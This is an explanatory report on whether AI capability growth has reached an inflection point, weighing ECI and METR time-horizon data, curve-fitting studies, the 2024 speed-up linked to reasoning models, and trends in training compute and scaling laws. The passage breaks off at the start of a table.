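# Whether rapid AI progress marks an inflection point: the evidence on compute, capital and training data

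## What an inflection point would be

AI systems built on large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, have grown more capable every year since about 2020. Observers disagree about whether the pace has changed. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, told an industry conference in December 2026 that progress had accelerated sharply that year and would do so again in 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). The futurist Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, expects very fast progress but sees no signs of acceleration. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, think it plausible that the field has already passed the middle of an S-curve, in which growth speeds up and then slows towards a ceiling.

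Much of the public argument depends on the phrase "inflection point", which has at least five meanings, two of them nearly opposite.

### Five meanings

In calculus, an inflection point is where a curve stops bending upward and starts bending downward, or the reverse. If f is the level of capability, then f′ is the pace of progress and f″ is the change in that pace, and f″ changes sign at an inflection point. The standard S-curve has one inflection point, halfway up, where growth is fastest and begins to slow. Ge and colleagues use the phrase in this strict sense, so they treat a past inflection point as a reason to take a coming plateau seriously.

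Investors who write about AI can mean nearly the opposite. Tunguz, a technology investor, called October 2024 a "critical inflection point" because performance took on "a new slope" then. Polar Capital Technology Trust (2026), an investment fund, expected a "decisive inflection point" in 2026 and attributed it to "discontinuous progress", which sounds more like a sudden jump than a change in slope.

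The business use comes from Andy Grove, who led the chip maker Intel. His 1996 book *Only the Paranoid Survive* popularized the term "strategic inflection point", which Fortune quotes him defining as a time when the fundamentals of a business "are about to change". This definition doesn't depend on the shape of a curve, and the change can be good or bad for the business. In a passage that the management blog Rise With Drew reproduces, Grove adds that it may just as likely be "the beginning of the end". A company can reach this kind of inflection point even if AI keeps improving at the same rate, once a model can do some job more cheaply than the company does.

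Some of the evidence for a turning point in 2026 is of this business kind. In *Welcome to the singularity*, Kahn (2026) reports that new sign-ups at the payments company Stripe rose 50% year over year, and that Stripe's founders date "the singularity" from 1 January 2026. (The singularity is a hypothetical point after which AI drives technological change faster than people can follow.) Kahn writes that the acceleration of change is not up for debate. He may be right about business formation, but Stripe's figures concern what people do with AI and don't measure how fast the models improve.

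The remaining three meanings do concern the pace of improvement, and a made-up index makes them easy to tell apart. Suppose that the best AI score rises by 6 points a year. In a one-off jump, a new method adds 10 points in a single month and the old pace then resumes: the score stays 10 points above the old trend for good, but it never pulls further away. In a slope break, the score rises by 14 points a year from some date onward, so the lead over the old trend widens by 8 points every year. Growth that keeps accelerating has no settled new pace at all. Its yearly gain goes from 6 to 9 to 14 to 21, and so on. (The rates of 6 and 14 are not arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, from a research group that tracks the field, gives 14 points a year for the best models since September 2024 and 6 for models of the older type.)

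Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight of these shapes as equations, from a straight line, y = a + bt, to a hyperbola, y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which goes to infinity at the finite date t₀ and is the closest mathematical equivalent of a singularity. On three of four measures, a jump combined with a steeper slope predicted best. Several curves that keep accelerating also did well, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for any particular shape.

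A jump and a slope break are hard to tell apart while the data are fresh, because both put the newest points above the old line. The blogger Zvi discusses a current example in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that develops its own successors). He grants that someone who looks only at the models Anthropic has released could see a single step up at Mythos and an unchanged pace otherwise, but he thinks that reading fails once the company's unreleased models are included.

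### One curve, several axes

Even with the meanings apart, the same numbers can look like acceleration or like slowing. Take the logistic curve, the standard S-curve, with a ceiling of 100:

f(t) = 100 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Let t count years. The ratios below come from the unrounded levels.

| Year t | Level | Gain over the previous year | Ratio to the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8 | | |
| −3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 2.64 |
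| −2 | 11.9 | 7.2 | 2.51 |
| −1 | 26.9 | 15.0 | 2.26 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 23.1 | 1.86 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 23.1 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 88.1 | 15.0 | 1.20 |

Progress on this curve accelerates until year 0 if measured by yearly gains, but slows from the first row if measured by ratios. The proportional growth rate at any moment is 1 − f/100, which starts near 1 and only falls. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, the curve therefore bends downward along its whole length and has no inflection point. The logarithm of the odds, ln(f/(100 − f)), equals t exactly, so on a log-odds axis the curve is a straight line.

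METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, which assumes a constant doubling time. Growth at a constant doubling time looks like acceleration on a linear axis, but on a logarithmic axis acceleration means that the doubling time gets shorter.

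Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of METR's 15 leading models and got an inflection point on 6 June 2025. Their curve fits the data much more closely than METR's exponential does (a mean squared error of 27 against 340). The comparison is weakened by a difference they acknowledge, which is that they minimised error in the horizons themselves, while METR minimised error in their logarithms. Without logarithms, the long horizons of the latest models dominate the fit, so a few points from 2025 largely determine the inflection date. They also concede that the data alone cannot rule out either an exponential or a plateau. The paper nevertheless appeared at a 2026 machine-learning conference under a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

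The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ("sigmoid" is another word for S-curve) ranks the paper first in a list of S-curves that forecasters expected to flatten too early, because the next model released did not follow the predicted flattening. The list also includes solar power, where forecasters predicted year after year that installations would level off, but they kept growing.

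Choosing a more natural measure does not remove the problem. A post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's technology-policy centre, charts chess programs by Elo rating, a scale on which a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%. Ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years while the computing power the programs used grew exponentially. The post presents this as exponential input producing only linear output. But each 100 Elo points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8, so a linear rise in ratings is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether progress is linear or exponential depends on the scale used to measure it, so a claim of acceleration means little until the scale is known.

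### How a model is made

Understanding what might have caused a change of pace requires knowing what goes into a model. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion. Developers set a model's parameters in two broad stages of training, then put the model to use.

The first stage is pretraining. The developer splits a huge body of text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) gives the usual ratio as about four tokens to three English words, and puts GPT-4's training text at almost 13 trillion tokens, more than 2,000 times the English Wikipedia. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more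 likely. This process repeats trillions of times.

All of this is arithmetic, and researchers call the amount of it compute. They count it in FLOP, which are single operations such as an addition or a multiplication. *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (Henshall, 2023) gives an estimate of 21 septillion FLOP (2.1 × 10²⁵) for GPT-4. Model size, data and compute have to grow together. Roughly, every token passes through every parameter, so ten times the parameters and ten times the text need about a hundred times the compute.

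The second stage, which has grown in importance since 2024, is reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this well because a computer can check the answers. A reasoning model is one that has learned, mostly through RL, to write out long working before it answers. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

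Running a finished model, called inference, also takes compute. A reasoning model uses more per question because its working can run to many thousands of tokens. Developers also use compute for experiments that never become a product (R&D compute). So "AI uses more compute" can refer to training, inference or research, and compute for each may grow at a different rate.

Money contributes to AI progress mostly by buying compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* names three sources of growth in training compute: more chips working in parallel, longer training runs, and chips that do more per dollar. Using more chips requires large capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres. The largest data centres take about two years to build, so part of the money that companies commit today cannot contribute to a model until well after the spending is reported.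 Money also pays for researchers and data. Pretraining uses data in the form of text, while RL uses tasks with some means of grading them. Better methods, which Henshall calls algorithms and lists beside compute and data, are a further input that lets a developer reach the same ability with less compute and data.

Epoch AI notes that heavier use of RL, more inference compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of one another in 2024. The timing of an inflection point therefore cannot show which of them mattered.

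### Four questions for the evidence

Convincing evidence that capability growth changed pace would show a slope break or continuing acceleration, since a one-time jump leaves the pace unchanged. It would also use a measure whose scale wasn't chosen to produce that result. The case is stronger if the change appears across many kinds of work. The speed-ups that Epoch AI found are concentrated in mathematics and programming, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show much slower growth than benchmarks do.

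If the pace did change, the next step is to establish whether any input changed pace at the same time. An input that was growing just as fast before a slope break does not explain it, however fast that growth was. If each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of index points, compute that grows by a steady factor each year produces a straight line, whatever the size of the factor. The line steepens only if the factor rises, each increase starts to add more points, or a new input appears. Epoch AI puts the growth of training compute at five times a year since 2020, a single rate for the years before and after September 2024, so compute growth alone does not easily explain a break at that date. AI's own help with AI research may be a new input. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR attributes most of a recent speed-up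 at Anthropic to such help.

Computing has seen such a change before in at least one input. According to Our World in Data, the compute behind notable AI models doubled about every two years from 1950 to 2010 and has doubled about every six months since then. The faster growth has held for well over a decade.

Another question is whether the change can last. Ge and colleagues also propose a better S-curve model than the single fit to METR's data, in which capability is the product of two S-curves, one for the base model that pretraining yields and one for reasoning. They prove that a product of staggered S-curves can keep growing until the last of them passes its midpoint, after which it flattens. On this view, a long, steady rise depends on new methods taking over from old ones, and it ends when none does. Astral Codex Ten describes the airspeed record in much the same way. Propellers gave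 way to jets, each generation of engine reached its limit, and the record finally stopped at about 3,500 km/h. The two sides agree more than their titles suggest, but they disagree about whether to count on another new method.

For someone with no theory of where the next method will come from, the essay offers Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a trend will continue for about as long as it already has. In the essay's version, a trend that has lasted T years has a T/(T + s) chance of lasting at least s more. Counted from 2019, the long trend has lasted seven years, so the chance that it ends within the next two is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. The same formula gives an even chance that the faster pace ends within two years, because it is only about two years old if counted from September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared.

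## Whether measured capability is rising faster

Most of the evidence for the faster pace comes from METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI gives each model a single score, which Epoch AI estimates from dozens of tests. Both measures suggest that progress sped up in 2024, but the size of the speedup depends heavily on where the comparison starts. Since then, the ECI scores of the best public models have risen in almost a straight line.

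### How the two measures work

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and it can track progress only for a while. Scores start near zero, climb, and then level off because few questions remain to get right. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted growth curves to the best scores on five well-known benchmarks. An S-curve fitted best on three. One of those curves levelled off at 94% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and another at 92% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Models may therefore still be improving when scores level off near the top of an old benchmark, and a rush of high scores on a new one doesn't show that they have accelerated.

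A long record therefore needs many benchmarks joined together. The method behind the ECI comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows this equation:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's capability. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, which measures how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. Psychologists use the same equation to score exams and call it a two-parameter logistic model, because each test item has a difficulty and a slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. In the paper's units, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, they would score 31% and 79%.

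Researchers know only the scores, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce those scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The oldest and newest models may share no benchmark, but chains of models with overlapping benchmarks connect them. The fit does not use release dates, so any trend over time has to come from the scores.

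The equation does not fix the scale's zero or unit, since adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty changes nothing. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one unit in the paper equals about 24 index points.

METR's method starts from human working time. Each task has a duration t, the time a skilled person needs for it. The model attempts the tasks, and METR fits its chance of success, p, with an equation that Ge and colleagues write as:

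p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here h is the time horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a one-hour horizon solves 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The equation has the same form as the ECI's, with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. The tasks are mostly software work. They range from small programming steps, through longer jobs in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, to open-ended research engineering that takes an expert about eight hours.

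The two measures move together. When Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with the logarithm of METR's horizons, a straight line accounted for 85% of the variation. By their conversion, a gain of 14 ECI points a year corresponds to a horizon that doubles in slightly less than four months.

### Eight curves on four measures

A curve with more free parameters than a straight line will nearly always fit past data better. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI therefore compared curves by how well they predicted later data, using expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a given date, predicted the later ones and recorded the error, then moved the date forward by one model and repeated this. It chose in advance to rank the curves by their errors over the six months after each cut-off.

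| Curve | Equation | Progress it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and others | A jump, a new pace, or both |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a break | Constant pace, or one change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Slow acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Pace grows by a fixed amount each year |
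| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Acceleration at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | y = a + beᶜᵗ | Pace grows by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite at the date t₀ |

The list does not include an S-curve, so the comparison was between steady and faster progress and did not test for an approaching ceiling.

Epoch AI fitted the curves to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, and two indexes Epoch AI built itself, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of machine-learning programming. On every measure except WeirdML V2, fitting one line to reasoning models and another to the remaining models gave the best predictions. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as steeply as the other.

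Frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, so Epoch AI repeated its analysis with daily values interpolated between records, and again with only the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The broad conclusions held. It also checked whether dropping single data points changed the ranking of the curves, though it describes this check as approximate and not a formal test.

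On WeirdML V2 a single straight line did best. Epoch AI suspects the benchmark's conditions matter, because a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The timing of the data could also explain the result. Only about a year of WeirdML V2 data precedes the reasoning models, and the first cut-off for this index is January 2025, four months after o1-preview came out, so every forecast in the test covers a period in which the change had already happened. This exception is therefore weak evidence for or against an acceleration.

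The agreement among the other measures is also weaker evidence than it looks. The mathematics index draws on MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and a set of mock papers for an American competition, all of which Ho and colleagues list among the benchmarks in their capability scale. The winning curve also has an advantage because it uses the type of each model, which Epoch AI supplies, while the other seven use only dates.

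### The size of the break

Ho and colleagues had already looked for the date at which progress changed speed. They fitted a line with one bend to their frontier models, and the best fit put the bend in April 2024. The slope was 0.352 units a year before that date and 0.689 after, or roughly 8 and 16 points a year on the ECI. The ratio of 1.95 was just below the factor of two they had set as the threshold for an acceleration. On simulated data with no acceleration, the procedure still reported one 38% of the time on average, and 54% of the time in the worst setting. By their account, a forecaster who had extended the old line in September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated the following year's progress.

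A later Epoch AI analysis of 17 record-setting models, going back to December 2021, gives the break firmer support. In the best fit, the rate of improvement rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year on 8 April 2024. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, a line with a break beat a single straight line in 80% to 90% of the samples, depending on how heavily the criterion penalised extra parameters. Based on the resampling, the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and its date anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024.

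Even the latest of those dates falls before September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. The method of fitting may explain the gap. The two segments have to meet, so the line cannot jump in September and must start climbing faster some months earlier to reach a higher level by then. A newer analysis by Epoch AI, with data from 1 September 2026, drops this requirement and fits separate lines to reasoning models and others. On 12 September 2024, the release date of o1-preview, the reasoning line stands at 137.3 and the other at 132.6. Extended backwards, the lines cross in early February 2024. A jump in September followed by a steeper slope would therefore produce a bend close to the one in spring 2024 if the segments had to meet.

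The model scores used in that analysis also allow a simpler calculation, which compares one record-setting model with a later one. Claude Fable 5 is the newest record-setting model in the data.

| From | To | ECI | Time taken | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 126.2 to 130.0 | 15 months | 3.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | o1-mini (September 2024) | 130.0 to 136.6 | 12 weeks | 29 |
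| o1-mini (September 2024) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 136.6 to 150.0 | 11 months | 14.8 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 150.0 to 162.5 | 10 months | 14.9 |

The step to o1-mini took 12 weeks. At the rate of the previous 15 months it would have taken more than two years.

The new pace of 14.9 points a year is about five times the old pace of 3.0. This is the most dramatic figure from the index and also the least reliable. It depends on two models, including GPT-4, whose score has a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. The old pace would be 7.3 points a year if GPT-4's score were at the lower end of that interval, and zero if it were at the upper end.

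Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models is a steadier baseline. It runs through ten record-setting models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, half of which came out after o1-preview, and rises by 6.4 points a year. The line for reasoning models rises by 14.2 points a year, which is 2.2 times as fast on this comparison. Starting in December 2021 instead, as in the analysis with the bent line, raises the baseline to 8.3 points a year and lowers the speed-up to 1.85 times.

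The low baseline also covers the period just after GPT-4, when progress was slower than in the years before. METR's older estimates, as Epoch AI lists them, give a time horizon of 0.15 minutes for GPT-3 in May 2020, 5.4 minutes for GPT-4, 18.7 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The doubling time was therefore about 200 days up to GPT-4, 260 days from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 130 days from there to Claude Opus 4.5. A comparison that begins with GPT-4 measures a fast period against an unusually slow one, so "about twice as fast" is a fairer summary than "five times".

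METR's own fits also get steeper as the starting date moves forward. On the task set METR introduced in January 2026, the doubling time is 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. The choice of tasks accounts for part of this, since the figure from 2024 was 109 days on the previous set. Enlarging the set from 170 to 228 tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend.

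METR's task set has few tasks long enough to measure the newest models. Only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on five of them. The other 26 durations are estimates. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 320 minutes on the new set, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. METR publishes an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but none for the much-quoted figure of 89 days.

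### Whether the scale itself bent

A ratio between two slopes doesn't depend on the zero or the unit of the index, but it does depend on whether a one-point gain represents the same increase in capability at 150 as at 130. The logistic equation assumes that it does. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, it treats the steps from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88% and from 88% to 95% as equal gains in capability. Another equation would space the models differently. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it reproduced the scores about as well. The benchmark data are therefore not enough to determine which spacing is right, or whether there is one true spacing.

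This objection does not apply to rankings, because stretching the scale cannot change which of two models scores higher. In Epoch AI's data, o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and no model without reasoning beat it until GPT-4.5 at the end of February 2025, five and a half months later. By then o1 had reached 142.7, with a 90% interval entirely above GPT-4.5's. The jump when reasoning models arrived is therefore fairly well established, but the change of slope afterwards is less certain.

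The scores of the non-reasoning models add to the doubt. They rose by 3 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then by 7.6 points in just over eight months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4.5, a rate of 11 points a year. Perhaps ordinary models also began to improve faster in mid-2024, in which case the change was not confined to reasoning models. Or points above 130 may be easier to gain, so that any kind of model would appear to speed up once it reached that range. There are too few models, and the intervals are too wide, to rule out either explanation.

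Both measures may share a more serious flaw. People write new benchmarks to tell current models apart, and more than half of those that Ho and colleagues list date from 2024 or 2025. If the newer tests lean towards long chains of reasoning, which reasoning models handle well, the capability scale becomes biased towards those models just as they arrive. The ECI's equation allows each benchmark its own difficulty and slope, but it assumes that one kind of capability underlies all the scores.

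METR's horizon could have a similar problem. Its shortest tasks and its longer ones come from different collections, but the equation gives each model a single β for all of them. If a small real improvement changes success rates more on the long tasks than on the short ones, the horizon would climb faster once models moved from one collection to the other, even if the underlying improvement continued at the same pace. Nobody has shown that this explains the break. But the ECI and METR's horizon cannot count as independent evidence, because both fit the same logistic form to a combined set of easier and harder tests.

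Some evidence suggests that a single number now describes models less well than it used to. Krakauer used principal component analysis to find the combination of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models. On four benchmarks, this combination accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onward. Four models are too few to support a firm conclusion, as he acknowledges, and saturation may explain part of the decline, because when models all score near the top of a test, the differences between them are mostly noise. If the decline is real, the recent slope of any combined index depends more than it used to on which benchmarks it includes.

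Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, and in 95% of cases the average pace since 2023 stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. This supports the estimate of the overall rate, but not the claim that the rate changed. They also compared benchmarks on which leading developers publish results with benchmarks on which they don't, in case developers were training their models to do well on the published ones. Models did 0.12 units better on those benchmarks, equal to about two and a half months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant.

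The speed-up may not apply equally to all skills. The ECI includes tests of creative writing, video and geography, but Ho and colleagues concede that it probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also found signs that models specialise. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall capability predicts and worse on one that requires reading images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark.

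METR designed its tasks to cover software work. Answers in mathematics and programming can be checked automatically, which makes both fields well suited to reinforcement learning and easy to build benchmarks for. The best-measured fields are therefore also where one would expect the fastest gains. Epoch AI says the main limit on its study is the lack of benchmarks that span enough generations of models, and it wants more of them outside these two fields. For other kinds of work, the 2024 break remains a reasonable guess.

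### The line since 2024

A single break in 2024 does not show that progress is still speeding up. On the ECI, the pace was steady from late 2024 to June 2026. The rates of progress from o1-mini to GPT-5 and from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 differ by 0.1 points a year. The 13 record-setting models along Epoch AI's reasoning line all lie within about 2.2 points of it, which is equal to about eight weeks of progress.

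A second speed-up of similar size would probably be visible by now. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, a doubling of the pace became detectable within two or three months, provided that all models accelerated and the data were only moderately noisy. A smaller change could still go undetected. The doubts about spacing apply here too, because a straight line on the ECI might be a curve on another scale. On METR's scale, the same models show exponential growth with a constant doubling time. The public record also omits the unreleased models on which Zvi bases his case for a recent speed-up at Anthropic.

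### The S-curve hypothesis

Ge and colleagues look at the same recent gains and think they may soon run out. Their two-part model, with one S-curve for base ability and another for reasoning, gives the time horizon as:

h = γ₁ × B × (1 + γ₂ × R)

B is base ability, including the effect of later training unrelated to reasoning. R is reasoning ability, which is zero for a model without reasoning. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The formula multiplies the two contributions because reasoning training does little for a weak base model and a great deal for a strong one.

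Ge and colleagues fitted curves for base and reasoning ability to the 15 leading models in METR's data up to November 2025. In their fit, base ability passes its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning ability on 6 June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. They present this as a plausible alternative to the exponential, not as a rigorous forecast.

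Later models fairly clearly contradict the simpler curve that Ge and colleagues fitted, a single S-curve with its inflection point in June 2025. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point. On the task set they used, METR estimated time horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 138 minutes for GPT-5, released in August. A curve with its midpoint between those two models would level off between about three and four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five days after the last model in their data, reached 289 minutes, slightly above that range but with an interval wide enough to be compatible with it. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is about 12 hours. Long horizons are hard to measure, but measurement error is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

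The two-part model is harder to test because its forecast barely differs from an exponential before July 2026, so strong results in the first half of that year are not evidence for or against it. It also predicts that fast growth in reasoning will end more than six months after the newest model in the data. A logistic curve well below its midpoint is almost exponential. At 12% of its ceiling, for example, it is only about 12% below the matching exponential. METR's interval for GPT-5 on that task set runs from 68 to 281 minutes, which is too wide to give much evidence of where the curve will bend.

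Base ability offers a better test. Percentage growth along an S-curve slows from the start, and the ECI behaves roughly like the logarithm of the time horizon. So if base ability followed an S-curve with a midpoint in November 2024, the best non-reasoning models should have gained fewer ECI points each year. In Epoch AI's scores, their gains instead rose from 3 to 11 points a year, starting in mid-2024. GPT-4's uncertain score weakens this evidence, and a distorted scale would weaken it further. The comparison also ends in February 2025, because Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model.

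Epoch AI's scores of 1 September 2026, which cover the months after the predicted turn, show no new record since Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 came within 1.5 points of it in July. A 12-week gap is not unusual, since 15 weeks passed between o1 and the next record, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a period that is not now generally considered a plateau. Epoch AI's straight-line projection reaches about 170 at the start of 2027, with a 90% range from 166 to 176. If no model beats Claude Fable 5's score, the record will be below the projection's 90% range from mid-September 2026 onward.

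## How much more computing power AI uses

Growth in computing power is the standard explanation for fast AI progress. It explains well why models keep improving, but it explains the faster pace since 2024 less well, because the largest training runs were already growing about fivefold a year long before then. Around 2024, developers changed how they used their compute. Reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning went from using very little of it to using a great deal within about a year.

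### Four factors in a training run

The compute in a training run is the product of four numbers:

training compute = chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved × time

The share of their maximum speed that chips achieve, called utilisation, is well below 100% because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. For example, leaked data cited by Transformer, a publication about AI, indicates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 performs at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so in 95 days at full speed the chips would have performed 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations (FLOP). The usual estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies a utilisation of about a third.

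The second run in the table below is hypothetical. It comes from a calculation of how much computing power Anthropic could have used for Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model when it appeared in April 2026. The calculation is on the page of *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong.

| Factor | GPT-4 | Hypothetical 2026 run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 25,000 A100s | 200,000 H100s | 8 |
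| Peak speed per chip (FLOP a second) | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 6.4 |
| Utilisation | 33% | 40% | 1.2 |
| Time | 95 days | 3 months | about 1 |
| Total (FLOP) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | about 60 |

Nearly all of the growth comes from the first two rows. The speed ratio slightly overstates the hardware improvement, because the second run uses 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. At the same precision, an H100 is only about three times as fast as an A100. The other factor of two comes from the lower precision, which works well enough for training but means that a FLOP in 2026 represents less computation than a FLOP in 2022.

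Broader data show a similar split between growth from more chips and growth from faster chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the number of chips in leading AI supercomputers and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6 times a year, so total performance grew about 2.5 times a year. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years from the mid-2000s to 2025, which is also about 1.6 times a year. Memory size and bandwidth doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Calculation speed has therefore grown faster than the rate at which memory can supply data, which makes high utilisation harder to achieve.

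The computing power of AI supercomputers has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year, while the compute used for training has grown by a factor of about five. Longer training runs, higher utilisation and smaller number formats may explain the difference. The supercomputer data may also miss some of the growth, because they cover only 10–20% of existing capacity.

Longer training runs cannot add much more to the growth in compute. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, points out that a developer in the middle of a long run cannot use methods discovered after it began, so fast progress in methods favours shorter runs. If run length adds nothing, the post projects that training compute will grow by a factor of about 3.5 a year, with spending growing by a factor of 2.6 and computation per dollar by 1.35.

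### Current growth rates

Epoch AI's figures cover different periods and different quantities, and many arguments about compute mix them up.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest language models | 5 times (90% interval 4 to 6) | Since 2020 |
| Cost of training | 3.5 times | No dates given |
| Performance per dollar of AI chips sold | 1.49 times (90% interval 1.36 to 1.66) | Early 2023 to end of 2025 |
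| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | Since 2024 |
| Capacity of the largest AI data centre | 3.3 times (doubling every seven months) | Since August 2024 |
| OpenAI's total compute | About 4 times | End of 2023 to end of 2025 |

The figures in the first three rows are consistent. If spending on a training run grows by a factor of 3.5 each year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute as the year before, compute grows by a factor of 5.2 a year. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of that growth, and more compute per dollar accounts for the rest.

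The computing power that a dollar buys has grown unevenly. Epoch AI divides the combined performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. This performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The measure uses peak speeds from specification sheets, so real performance per dollar may have grown at a different rate. It also values the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves at close to cost, so they look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

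### What ten times more compute buys

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and compute. The best known comes from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who fitted it to more than 400 training runs and used their results to design a model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the model's average error per token, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error from a model being too small, and the third is the error from too little data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

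Compute enters through a second formula:

C ≈ 6ND

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. With a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must therefore train on less text. Error is lowest when aA/Nᵃ = bB/Dᵇ. Combined with C = 6ND, this means that the best model size grows as C^0.45, the best amount of text grows as C^0.55, and the avoidable error, L − E, shrinks as C^−0.154. The last exponent is −ab/(a + b), or −0.0952/0.62.

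| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Avoidable error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
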